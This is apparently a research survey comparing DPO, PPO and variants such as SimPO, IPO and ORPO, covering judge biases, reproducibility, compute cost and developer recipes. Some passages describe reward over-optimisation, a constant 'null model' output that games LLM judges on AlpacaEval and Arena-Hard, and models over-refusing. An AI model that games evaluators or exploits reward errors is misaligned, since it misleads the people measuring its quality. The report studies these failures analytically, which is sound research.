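$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The term $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is. Dividing by $s$, the standard deviation of these differences, puts all models on one scale, and the tanh function limits the effect of extreme lengths. The last term adjusts for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. To get the length-controlled win rate, the software sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions.

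Suppose $\theta$ is −0.2, $\phi$ is 1, the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The predicted probability of a win is $\sigma(-0.2 + 0.76)$, or 64%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 45%, so the model is now predicted to lose to the baseline.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores for the three prompts become 41.9%, 50.0% and 51.6%. This is a large improvement, though the concise prompt still lowers its score by 8 points. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rises from 0.94 to 0.98. But the method assumes that extra length has no value in itself, so it can remove credit for useful detail.

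Controlling for length does not correct for other aspects of style. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert describes the PPO models from Ivison and colleagues' experiments as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged", despite their high length-controlled scores. Li and colleagues' correction for Arena-Hard also accounts for headings, bold text and lists. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its corrected score from 41.7 to 39.8.

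### A constant answer near the top

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) exposed a more basic weakness by testing a "null model" that ignored the prompt and always returned the same text. It had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The text confused the judge about which answers it was comparing, and the team developed it without using the benchmarks' prompts.

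A high score therefore does not prove that a model answers questions at all. The length correction made the problem worse here by raising the short text's win rate almost 10 points from the raw 76.9%.

The result does not suggest that ordinary DPO or PPO models get their scores this way. Constant texts containing only self-praise or an instruction to choose them won less than 1% of the time. Finding the successful text required a deliberate search, and anyone who read a few of the outputs would notice it. A milder problem is more likely in normal training. Datasets such as UltraFeedback contain labels from language models, so a policy can learn the preferences of a model similar to the judge even if nobody intends to cheat.

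### Why quality rises and then falls

A policy can also exploit its reward model. This leads to reward over-optimisation, where training keeps raising the reward model's score while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls.

Suppose half of the reference model's answers are ordinary, with a true quality of 0, and nearly all the others are good, with a quality of 1. One answer in 1,000 is bad, with a quality of −1, but the reward model wrongly scores it 3. It scores all the others correctly. The closed-form solution to the shared objective then gives these optimal policies:

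| β | Good answers | Bad answers | KL divergence | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 72.3% | 1.1% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 78.4% | 2.7% | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 8.8% | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 38.3% | 60.3% | 3.71 | 2.19 | −0.22 |

At first, the policy mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones, because the bad ones are too rare to matter. As β falls, the policy multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring answers by larger factors, and the bad answers that the reward model's single mistake places among them come to dominate the output. The reward model's score rises throughout, so it doesn't show that the answers are getting worse.

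Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A fixed "gold" reward model played the part of people and labelled the data for a second reward model. They then optimised policies against the second model and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then declines.

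DPO has no separate reward model, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a variant whose loss is zero once the margin is large enough) with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Under all three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence, peaked and then fell. With a low β, most runs performed best after a quarter of the first epoch.

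IPO stayed closer to the reference model and over-optimised less, as its inventors had predicted. The 1B models deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO barely did. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so the policies also exploited features other than length. The experiment did not include PPO, so it cannot show whether models trained with PPO deteriorate sooner or later than these.

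### One checkpoint or a whole curve

Because of this curve, two final checkpoints can differ in quality even when the same method produced both. In the example with the faulty reward model, a run that stops at a KL divergence of 0.26 has a quality of 0.76, while a run on the same curve that continues to 3.71 has a quality of −0.22.

Real results also change with the point of comparison. *LSC-DPO* (2026) gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for DPO and for β-DPO, which adjusts β during training, from several starting values of β:

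| Starting β | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.2 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| β-DPO | 16.6 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

DPO leads by 2.6 points at 0.01 and trails by 2.1 at 0.10. Both gaps could be sampling error, but a paper that tested only one of these values could have reported either method as the winner. DPO's fall from 19.2 to 6.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

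A better way to compare the methods is to train each one with several values of β, save checkpoints during training and plot quality against KL divergence from the reference model. The plot shows whether one method does better at every KL divergence and which reaches the higher peak quality. Training loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward are easier to measure, but they can't replace this comparison, because Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that neither predicted win rates for models of a given size.

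The curve still depends on the judge. When Park and colleagues trained DPO on HH-RLHF for two epochs, its win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch, by which point its answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The length-corrected version improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate, at less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO quickly exploited GPT-4's bias toward longer answers and then learned little else.

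### Helpfulness, refusals and truthfulness

All these scores measure how much a judge likes an answer, usually to a harmless request. Alignment also includes refusing dangerous requests, answering safe ones that merely sound dangerous, and not stating falsehoods. Training can improve one of these while harming another. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, some PPO models became safer by refusing too often. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO did better than DPO on safety but worse on truthfulness. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, DPO made models comply with more unsafe requests, a change that a benchmark of ordinary instructions could easily have missed.

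Judges may not notice a false answer either. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 tests on maths questions, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, using Arena-Hard's prompt, picked the correct answer 56.6% of the time overall and 50.7% in its weakest category.

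*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found a correlation of 0.999 between four LLM judges' ratings of style and their overall scores. This does not prove that style caused the verdicts, since better models may also present their answers better. The paper proposes SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. Such tests make it harder for a well-presented wrong answer to score highly, but they cannot measure whether people find an open-ended answer useful. A comparison of DPO and PPO therefore needs both these tests and ratings of open-ended answers.

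## Why are so many claims to beat DPO or PPO hard to reproduce?

A claim that one training method beats another can break down in four ways:

- Nobody can check it, because the weights, code or settings are not public.
- Someone repeats the original recipe and does not get the reported score.
- The lead shrinks once the older method gets as much tuning as the new one.
- The lead does not carry over to another model, dataset or benchmark.

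The word "many" here reflects the judgement of researchers in the field rather than a count. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) reports that every variant of DPO is claimed to outperform the original, while fair and consistent comparisons are scarce. Zhao and colleagues also promote their own method, which gives them a reason to find fault with the others. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a fragmented literature in which many methods are claimed to be superior based on marginal differences. Lambert thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, yet many papers kept making minor changes to it.

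Both groups re-tested published methods, but neither repeated a published recipe exactly. Their results concern tuning and transfer, so they show that some reported leads are fragile but don't show that the original scores were wrong. An exact repeat could also mislead if it were run only once, as the failed 1B PPO runs by Huang and colleagues show.

### How the dispute grew

Two models provided the evidence for DPO in the autumn of 2023. Zephyr-β, a version of Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Tülu 2, which applied DPO to a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 7.89. Then Starling, which used an alternative to DPO and had only 7 billion parameters, scored 8.09. Lambert says this was higher than any model except GPT-4 at the time. Nvidia's SteerLM was another alternative, which fine-tuned models on responses labelled with attributes such as helpfulness.

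Lambert's slides list Starling and SteerLM as evidence that PPO and other reinforcement learning methods outperform DPO, but neither released model was trained with PPO. Starling's developers chose a model trained with advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), a different online method. In their preliminary experiment, DPO did not significantly improve on their starting model, OpenChat 3.5. OpenChat 3.5 had already been through a form of offline preference training, which they thought could explain the result. The four models also differed in their data and starting points, so their scores can't be used to rank the algorithms.

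The argument then moved to Twitter, and Lambert recorded it in Interconnects. On 21 November, Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor who works on RLHF, argued that DPO was poorly suited to initial training on real data because it lacks exploration and a reward. Three days later Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, posted a page of modifications in response to IPO's theoretical criticism. On 1 December Archit Sharma, another inventor, posted similar win rates on HH-RLHF for DPO, IPO and conservative DPO, a version that allows for wrong labels. The next day Mitchell posted results in which the methods shortened answers, the opposite of what people expected.

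Lambert judged the evidence inconclusive. He wanted "a web of more direct comparisons with shared code and detailed parameters" and expected the answer to take at least another six months. He attributed the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to their data and the search for good settings, and thought the first breakthroughs used DPO largely by chance. He had worked on Tülu 2, so he had little reason to play down its algorithm. The larger comparisons by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues followed in the spring and summer of 2024.

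### What the variants change in the loss

By then, researchers were publishing many new versions of DPO, beginning with IPO, which uses a squared loss. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from responses judged one at a time, so it needs no pairs. Its loss draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) drops the reference model and combines SFT with preference training in a single stage:

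$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_c) + \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(y_c)}{1-p_\theta(y_c)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r)}{1-p_\theta(y_r)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, and $\lambda$ weights the preference term.

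Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, also drops the reference model. It compares average log-probabilities and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

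Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50. The chosen response is far less probable as a whole, but its average log-probability per token is higher (−0.8 against −1.0), so SimPO scores it higher. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the value inside the logistic function is 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the scaled lead is still smaller than the required margin. ORPO converts the same averages to probabilities of 0.45 and 0.37, then to odds of 0.82 and 0.58. DPO also needs the reference model's probabilities to score the pair.

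The variants overlap more than you would expect from their names. Zhao and colleagues sorted them by seven ingredients, including length normalisation, a margin and an added SFT term. They showed that ORPO's preference term is close to length-normalised DPO without a reference model, which is also the core of SimPO, and that earlier researchers had missed the connection. New combinations keep appearing. For example, *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces SimPO's β and γ, which are hard to set, with a single value calculated from the reward gaps in the data, and reports better performance.

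### What fourteen papers let others check

Anyone with a model's weights can repeat the evaluation, try another judge or measure the length of the answers, but retraining the model requires the code, data and settings. Readers also need results over several seeds to judge how much of a lead could be due to chance, and details of the baseline's tuning to judge whether it was tuned well enough for a fair comparison.

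Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders test it, but may not be enough to explain its results. Lambert notes that XwinLM's developers said they had used RLHF to train the model, which dates from September 2023, but published no details and no paper. The 70B version was the first model to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but outsiders could not learn which part of the training had produced that score.

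The table covers 14 papers from 2023 to 2026, including some careful reproductions and tuning studies. Three of them are new to this report. *InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) changes DPO so that the model scores each response during training with the other response in the pair as context. *AdaDPO* (2026) presents a version of DPO with balanced gradient updates. *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (Yu, Qiu and Fu, 2026) applies standard DPO to a 7B chatbot.

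The sample is hand-picked, so its proportions do not represent the field. An item marked "not checked" may well be public, so the label is not equivalent to "no".

| Paper | Weights | Code | Data | Seeds | Tuning of baselines | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Not checked | Yes | Public | Not checked | PPO improved beyond library defaults on sentiment | Sentiment, summaries, dialogue |
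| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | Not checked | Not checked | Public | Not checked | More work on PPO than on DPO | Dialogue, safety, code |
| Ivison and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Public | Not checked | Both methods, in pilot runs | 11 benchmarks |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Public | Four | One learning rate throughout, no search | Reddit summaries |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024 | Not checked | Not checked | Public | Not checked | Two learning rates for PPO, no search reported for DPO | Summaries, dialogue |
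| Meng and colleagues (SimPO), 2024 | Yes | Not checked | Public | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Not checked | Yes | Public prompts | Not checked | Extra tuning for DPO and SimPO in the final comparison | AlpacaEval 2 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Public | Not checked | At least 24 settings per method | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, summaries, maths |
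| Li and colleagues (InSPO), 2025 | Not checked | Yes | Public | Not checked | Released models, not retrained | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench |
| Sun, 2026 | None given | None given | Public | None given | None described | AlpacaEval 2 |
| *AdaDPO*, 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | 16 settings per method | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat*, 2026 | Not checked | Yes | Listed, with splits | Several | Not checked | LLM judges, accuracy tests |
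| Mahadik and colleagues, 2026 | Not checked | Configurations and results | Public | One | Grid of learning rates and β | Several benchmarks |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | None given | Yes | Public | None given | No competing method | Text overlap, similarity, the researchers' own ratings |

Three papers in the table released their weights, two did not, and it is unclear whether the other nine did, so the table does not show that most papers withhold them. The data is usually public. Papers can provide much more, as *Random Is Hard to Beat* does by releasing the judge's exact prompts, the evaluation commands and the configuration files for every model, dataset and seed.

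Sun's paper has the most gaps. Its new method adds a penalty on the response that the reference model would give. Sun chose the settings for this penalty by their AlpacaEval 2 scores, then used the same scores to compare the method with others. On Llama 3 8B, SimPO scored 44.0, while the new method scored 46.4 with its best setting, 45.1 with its second-best and 43.5 with its fifth-best. The method's lead therefore depends partly on choosing the setting that was luckiest or best suited to AlpacaEval 2.

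Releasing code does not help much if the paper's description of the training is unreliable. Yu and colleagues list a batch size of 500 and one epoch, but anyone who used those settings would train a different model from the one they analyse, which was trained for three epochs. With 11,000 training pairs, three epochs at a batch size of 500 would take 66 steps, but their loss curve runs past step 30,000, which would fit a batch size of 1. Their stated learning rate is at least 100 times the usual rate for DPO, and the loss, which starts at 0.69 in DPO, reached 33.7 at one point.

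### A result cited for its opposite

Yu and colleagues also misreport the comparison by Xu and colleagues, citing it alongside Rafailov and colleagues for the claim that DPO can match or beat PPO in sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues' paper supports that claim, but Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead in dialogue and did not test sentiment control or summarisation.

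Yu and colleagues cite only Xu and colleagues for the claim that DPO is robust to distribution shift, meaning a change in the kind of input or response, but Xu and colleagues argued that DPO is vulnerable to it. Yu and colleagues never ran PPO, so their only evidence on how the two methods compare comes from citations. This mistake shows how a paper can add to DPO's reputation without adding evidence, though one case doesn't show how common the problem is.

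### What more equal tuning did to the leads

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and several variants. They sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a training pair. After one epoch, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10 points above DPO's. IPO, KTO and ORPO all scored below DPO, and ORPO did not improve on the starting model (22.91% against 22.92%).

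Training DPO and SimPO for three epochs and adjusting the settings of both raised DPO's score by 5.7 points and SimPO's by only 0.4, which cut SimPO's lead to 4.8 points. More than half of SimPO's original lead therefore came from stopping DPO too early or giving it poor settings. The choice of judge also mattered. With Llama 3 70B as the judge instead of GPT-4, SimPO's lead fell from 6.5 points to 0.8, and DPO had the higher win rate without length control.

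Several proposed improvements also failed to help. Adding only length normalisation to DPO raised the average of four AlpacaEval 2 scores by 1.8 points, but adding only IPO's squared loss lowered it by 1.2 points, and adding only a margin lowered it by 0.7. Adding an SFT term to length-normalised DPO lowered the average by 2.3 points.

RainbowPO, the method that Zhao and colleagues built from the useful ingredients, scored 51.7% after three epochs, 3.3 points above SimPO, but the two were level after one epoch. The team tuned the settings as they added each ingredient, so RainbowPO had more chances to improve than the methods it was compared with. One step, which added 1.1 points, changed only the warm-up phase of training, which is separate from the loss and might have improved DPO too.

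Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a broader test of eight losses, none of them their own. Four were pairwise and four pointwise. A pairwise loss depends on the gap between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. They started every method from an SFT model and searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. The table gives each method's best win rate in per cent, for summaries by Llama 3.2 3B and for Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B.

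| Method | Type of loss | Summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of one another. GPT-4o judged 500 summaries per method, so chance could produce gaps of that size. On Arena-Hard, SimPO's lead of 2.5 points over DPO is also just within the margin of error, while ASFT's deficit of 5.5 points is outside it. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, every method performs similarly to DPO or worse. That is a fair reading, although SimPO and ORPO scored slightly higher than DPO.

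Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more than its other details. With the 8B model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so random scores would put all four pairwise methods on top once in 70 times (p = 0.014). Gorbatovski and colleagues tentatively suggest that the two types of loss differ when training raises the scores of both responses. If both rise by 10, the gap stays the same, so a pairwise loss does not change. A pointwise loss pushes the rejected response's score back down, which may use up capacity that the model needs for harder examples.

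A re-test can be unfair to the new method as well as to the old one. The team had to change ORPO to test it fairly. In its original one-stage form, it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. With a separate SFT stage first and no SFT term in the loss, it scored 24.1%, level with DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the SFT term after that separate stage reduced the score to 13.4%. This may explain why ORPO did so badly when Zhao and colleagues applied it to a model that already followed instructions.

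*AdaDPO* is an example of equal tuning in a paper that introduces a method. It reports each method's best result from 16 combinations of learning rate and β. AdaDPO had the highest score on AlpacaEval 2, at 48.3%, but DPO was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard (42.9% against 41.5%). The paper treats the Arena-Hard difference as statistically insignificant and draws no conclusion from a gap of 0.02 points on MT-Bench.

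### Leads that change from one experiment to the next

SimPO's lead over DPO can be compared across three papers because all three used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, preference data derived from UltraFeedback, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Experiment | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, one epoch | 37.95 | 47.96 | 10.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, three epochs and more tuning | 43.65 | 48.40 | 4.8 |
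| Li and colleagues (InSPO), using SimPO's released models | 40.3 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Sun | 41.84 | 44.01 | 2.2 |

SimPO wins each time, so the direction of the result seems reliable for this model and benchmark, but the size of the win is not. Before any further training, the starting model scored 22.9% for Zhao and colleagues and 26.0% for Li and colleagues. That 3.1-point difference is larger than Sun's reported lead over SimPO with the same model, so a score from one paper cannot serve as the baseline in another.

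Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by evaluating the released models themselves. But they trained their own models for three epochs in a different software framework, even though they state in their table that all methods used identical training configurations. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, DPO gained 5.7 points from more epochs and tuning, so some of the improvement credited to InSPO could come from the training set-up.

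InSPO's improvements also varied with the starting model. Adding it to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.1 points with Mistral 7B but did not change it with Llama 3 8B. Adding it to ORPO raised the rate by 0.1 points with Mistral 7B and 7.2 points with Llama 3 8B. The paper's text reports gains of 0.6 to 8.5 points across the DPO family, but four of the ten changes in its table fall below that range. However, InSPO improved DPO's results on Arena-Hard with both models.

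Rankings can also change with the amount of SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained starting models on 1% to 100% of an SFT dataset. With 3%, ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO, but with the full dataset it did worse than both on Arena-Hard. Most methods reached at least 95% of their full performance with about 10% of the SFT data, so this reversal appeared only when data was scarce.

PPO's gains do not always transfer either. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that early attempts to use Ivison and colleagues' PPO set-up on other base models had been less successful than with Llama 2. However, PPO still led DPO in Ivison and colleagues' own runs with Llama 3 8B.

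### Why new variants keep appearing

DPO made preference training accessible to small teams. A new variant often needs only a one-line change to the loss in existing code. By mid-2024 TRL, a popular open-source library, offered seven loss functions for DPO training, with more on the way. Lambert expected this kind of growth because newcomers to a new field tend to make many first contributions before anyone does deeper work.

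A good PPO baseline takes much more work than a DPO baseline because it needs a reward model and careful tuning. Zhao and colleagues, Gorbatovski and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Sun all compare variants of DPO without running PPO, so their results cannot show whether any variant beats PPO, even where it beats standard DPO.

Selective publication can also make chance differences look like progress. Suppose 20 teams each test a variant exactly as good as DPO. With 805 AlpacaEval prompts and win rates near 50%, the measured difference would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. On average, the luckiest team would see a lead of about 4.7 points. If teams publish only their successes, readers see that lead without the failures that would put it in context, even if nobody cheated.

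Some evidence suggests that researchers feel a need to stand out. Lambert reported that IPO's inventors had singled out DPO because of its success, and he thought criticism had to be direct to be noticed. The incentive to claim a win is a plausible cause of fragile results, but none of these papers measures the size of its effect.

Other claims are hard to check because they come from unpublished industrial work. People in industry told Lambert off the record that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", but did not say on which benchmarks. The open experiments by Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led by 0.7 points. The difference could come from better data, larger reward models, better software or different tests. Some of Lambert's contacts considered the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken. Without the companies' models or results, outsiders cannot tell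 whether open PPO baselines are too weak or the industrial claims are overstated.

### Why researchers may not release weights

In April 2024, Lambert noted that WizardLM's official weights were unavailable because Microsoft was reviewing the release. Legal doubts may also keep teams from releasing models. Many early chat models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users, and Lambert calls the use of such data a legal grey area because most of these datasets lack a licence or consent. A company may also want to keep a commercially useful model to itself, and a team may worry about releasing a model that complies with harmful requests.

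Storage is a weaker excuse for not releasing models. An 8B model takes about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, so all 192 models from a search over 24 settings for each of eight methods would take about 3 terabytes. Keeping only the best model for each method would take 128 gigabytes. Teams that cannot release those models can still publish their answers to the benchmark prompts, which take up almost no space and let others repeat the judging.

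## What does each method cost, and what do developers use?

PPO takes several times as much computing time as DPO, mostly because it generates new responses throughout training. Since late 2024, several developers of open models have trained them on preferences with DPO, then used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some have replaced PPO with GRPO in that later stage.

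### How much memory each method needs

PPO uses four models. It trains the policy and value models and keeps the reference and reward models frozen. DPO uses only two models, the policy it trains and a frozen reference model.

Training a model takes far more memory than running a frozen one. In a common set-up, a frozen model needs 2 bytes per parameter, while a model in training needs about 16: 2 for the weights, 2 for the gradients and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages. At 8 billion parameters, a frozen model takes 16 gigabytes and one in training takes about 128.

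| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 288 GB |
| PPO with a verifiable reward | Policy, value | Reference | 272 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 160 GB |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| DPO with stored reference scores | Policy | None | 128 GB |

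These totals leave out intermediate results and the extra memory that PPO and GRPO need to generate text.

DPO trains on fixed responses, so developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them and remove the model before training. PPO cannot do this because it needs reference probabilities for responses that the policy writes during training. Lambert puts the saving at 50% of peak memory in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook. That would be right if the two models took up equal space, but in the example above the saving is only 11%.

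Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used this technique to train their 70B model with DPO. They also ran the chosen and rejected responses through the model separately instead of together, which lowered peak memory further. Training losses were almost identical with and without the two changes.

### Why generating responses takes so long

A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so a 1,000-token response takes 1,000 sequential passes through the model. When the response already exists, the model can process all its tokens in one forward pass and one backward pass. In the formal analysis in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the number of sequential steps grows with response length for PPO and GRPO, but not for DPO. Extra hardware can generate more responses at once, but each response must still be generated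 one token at a time.

Ivison and colleagues found that generation took more than 95% of PPO's training time, so removing the value model saves much more memory than time. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports the time per batch on two GPUs, averaged over three seeds: 14.1 minutes for PPO, 12.9 for GRPO and 12.7 for RLOO. GRPO and RLOO have no value model, but they were only about 10% faster than PPO. Repeated rounds of SFT on online batches still took 11.8 minutes, so most of the time seems to go to steps shared by all methods that work on fresh responses.

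Larger batches can speed up generation, since writing 512 responses at once takes only a little longer than writing 64. Ivison and colleagues tested this with the 13B model and UltraFeedback, keeping the number of gradient updates the same:

| Prompts per batch | Responses per prompt | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
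| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

With 512 prompts, the policy changes several times before finishing the batch, so later updates rely on slightly stale responses. At first this badly destabilised training, because the value model learned too slowly to give reliable advantages. The team fixed this by recalculating probabilities and values with the current models before each update.

The fastest version kept almost none of PPO's advantage, scoring 61.1 against 61.0 for DPO, which trained for 9 hours on the same dataset. However, the set-up in the first row scored 62.2 in the team's main comparison, so differences of half a point may be due to chance.

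The Tülu 3 developers instead gave generation its own GPUs and ran it at the same time as the policy updates, so that neither group of GPUs had to wait for the other. The policy always trained on the second most recent batch, so the data was slightly stale, but by a fixed amount, which makes a run easier to reproduce.

### What the training runs cost

Two projects published training times for both methods. The ratio compares total machine time, meaning hours multiplied by the number of machines or chips.

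| Run | PPO | DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B | 3 days on a size-256 TPUv3 pod | 9 hours on a size-128 or size-256 pod | 16 or 8 |
| Tülu 3, comparison during development | 28 hours on two machines | 4 hours on one machine | 14 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final stages | 65 hours on 8 GPUs | 10 hours on 8 GPUs | 6.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B, final stages | 60 hours on 48 GPUs | 19 hours on 64 GPUs | 2.4 |

A TPUv3 pod is a cluster of Google's AI chips. There are two ratios because Ivison and colleagues used two pod sizes and did not specify which one ran DPO. Their 13B reward model also took about 10 hours to train, slightly longer than the whole DPO run.

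The last two rows cover different training tasks, because the final PPO runs used verifiable rewards while DPO used preference pairs. For the 8B model, PPO took about 19 GPU-seconds per response, based on the planned 100,000 responses and including generation and four passes of updates. DPO took about 1 GPU-second for each of its 271,409 pairs.

DPO's training time doesn't include the work of making the preference pairs. For most of the Tülu 3 preference data, the developers sampled responses from four models for each prompt and had GPT-4o rate every response on four qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. But they could reuse those responses in any number of DPO runs, whereas each PPO run has to generate its own.

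DPO runs use fewer resources, which also leaves more room to experiment with data. Lambert and colleagues list 14 of the preference mixtures they tried with DPO, with average scores from 60.5 to 62.3. This 1.8-point range is probably partly due to chance, but it is more than twice PPO's average lead of 0.7 points in the Tülu 2 experiments. A team with a fixed budget may therefore gain more by testing different data with DPO than by switching to PPO.

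### What open developers report

The table lists recipes published since late 2024. The entries for SmolLM 3, LFM2 and Nemotron 3 follow the summary in Lambert's lecture.

| Model | Date | Preference training and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Length-normalised DPO after SFT, then PPO with verifiable rewards |
| OLMo 2 | January 2025 | DPO after SFT, then verifiable rewards with PPO (7B and 13B) or GRPO (32B) |
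| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | DPO on reasoning traces after SFT |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | DPO after SFT, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO on semi-online data, then verifiable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | DPO combined with binary classifier optimisation in one offline stage |
| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | DPO after SFT |

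A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before its answer. Binary classifier optimisation learns from responses individually labelled good or bad, so it does not need pairs. Lambert also names Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron-4 340B, both from 2024, among the models trained with DPO or one of its variants.

The Tülu 3 developers released average scores after each stage, so outsiders can see where the improvement came from:

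| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

For the 8B model, DPO added 4.1 points using 80 GPU-hours, and the PPO stage added 0.4 points using 520 GPU-hours. These figures don't show that DPO is the better algorithm, because DPO ran first, when there was more to improve, and the PPO stage targeted only maths and precise instructions. On the GSM8K maths benchmark, the PPO stage raised the model's score from 84.3 to 87.6.

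The averages also hide some losses. At 8B, AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than two fifths of DPO's gain, and the safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 during DPO. At 405B, DPO lowered the score on MATH, a harder maths benchmark, from 63.4 to 59.9, and the PPO stage then raised it to 67.3.

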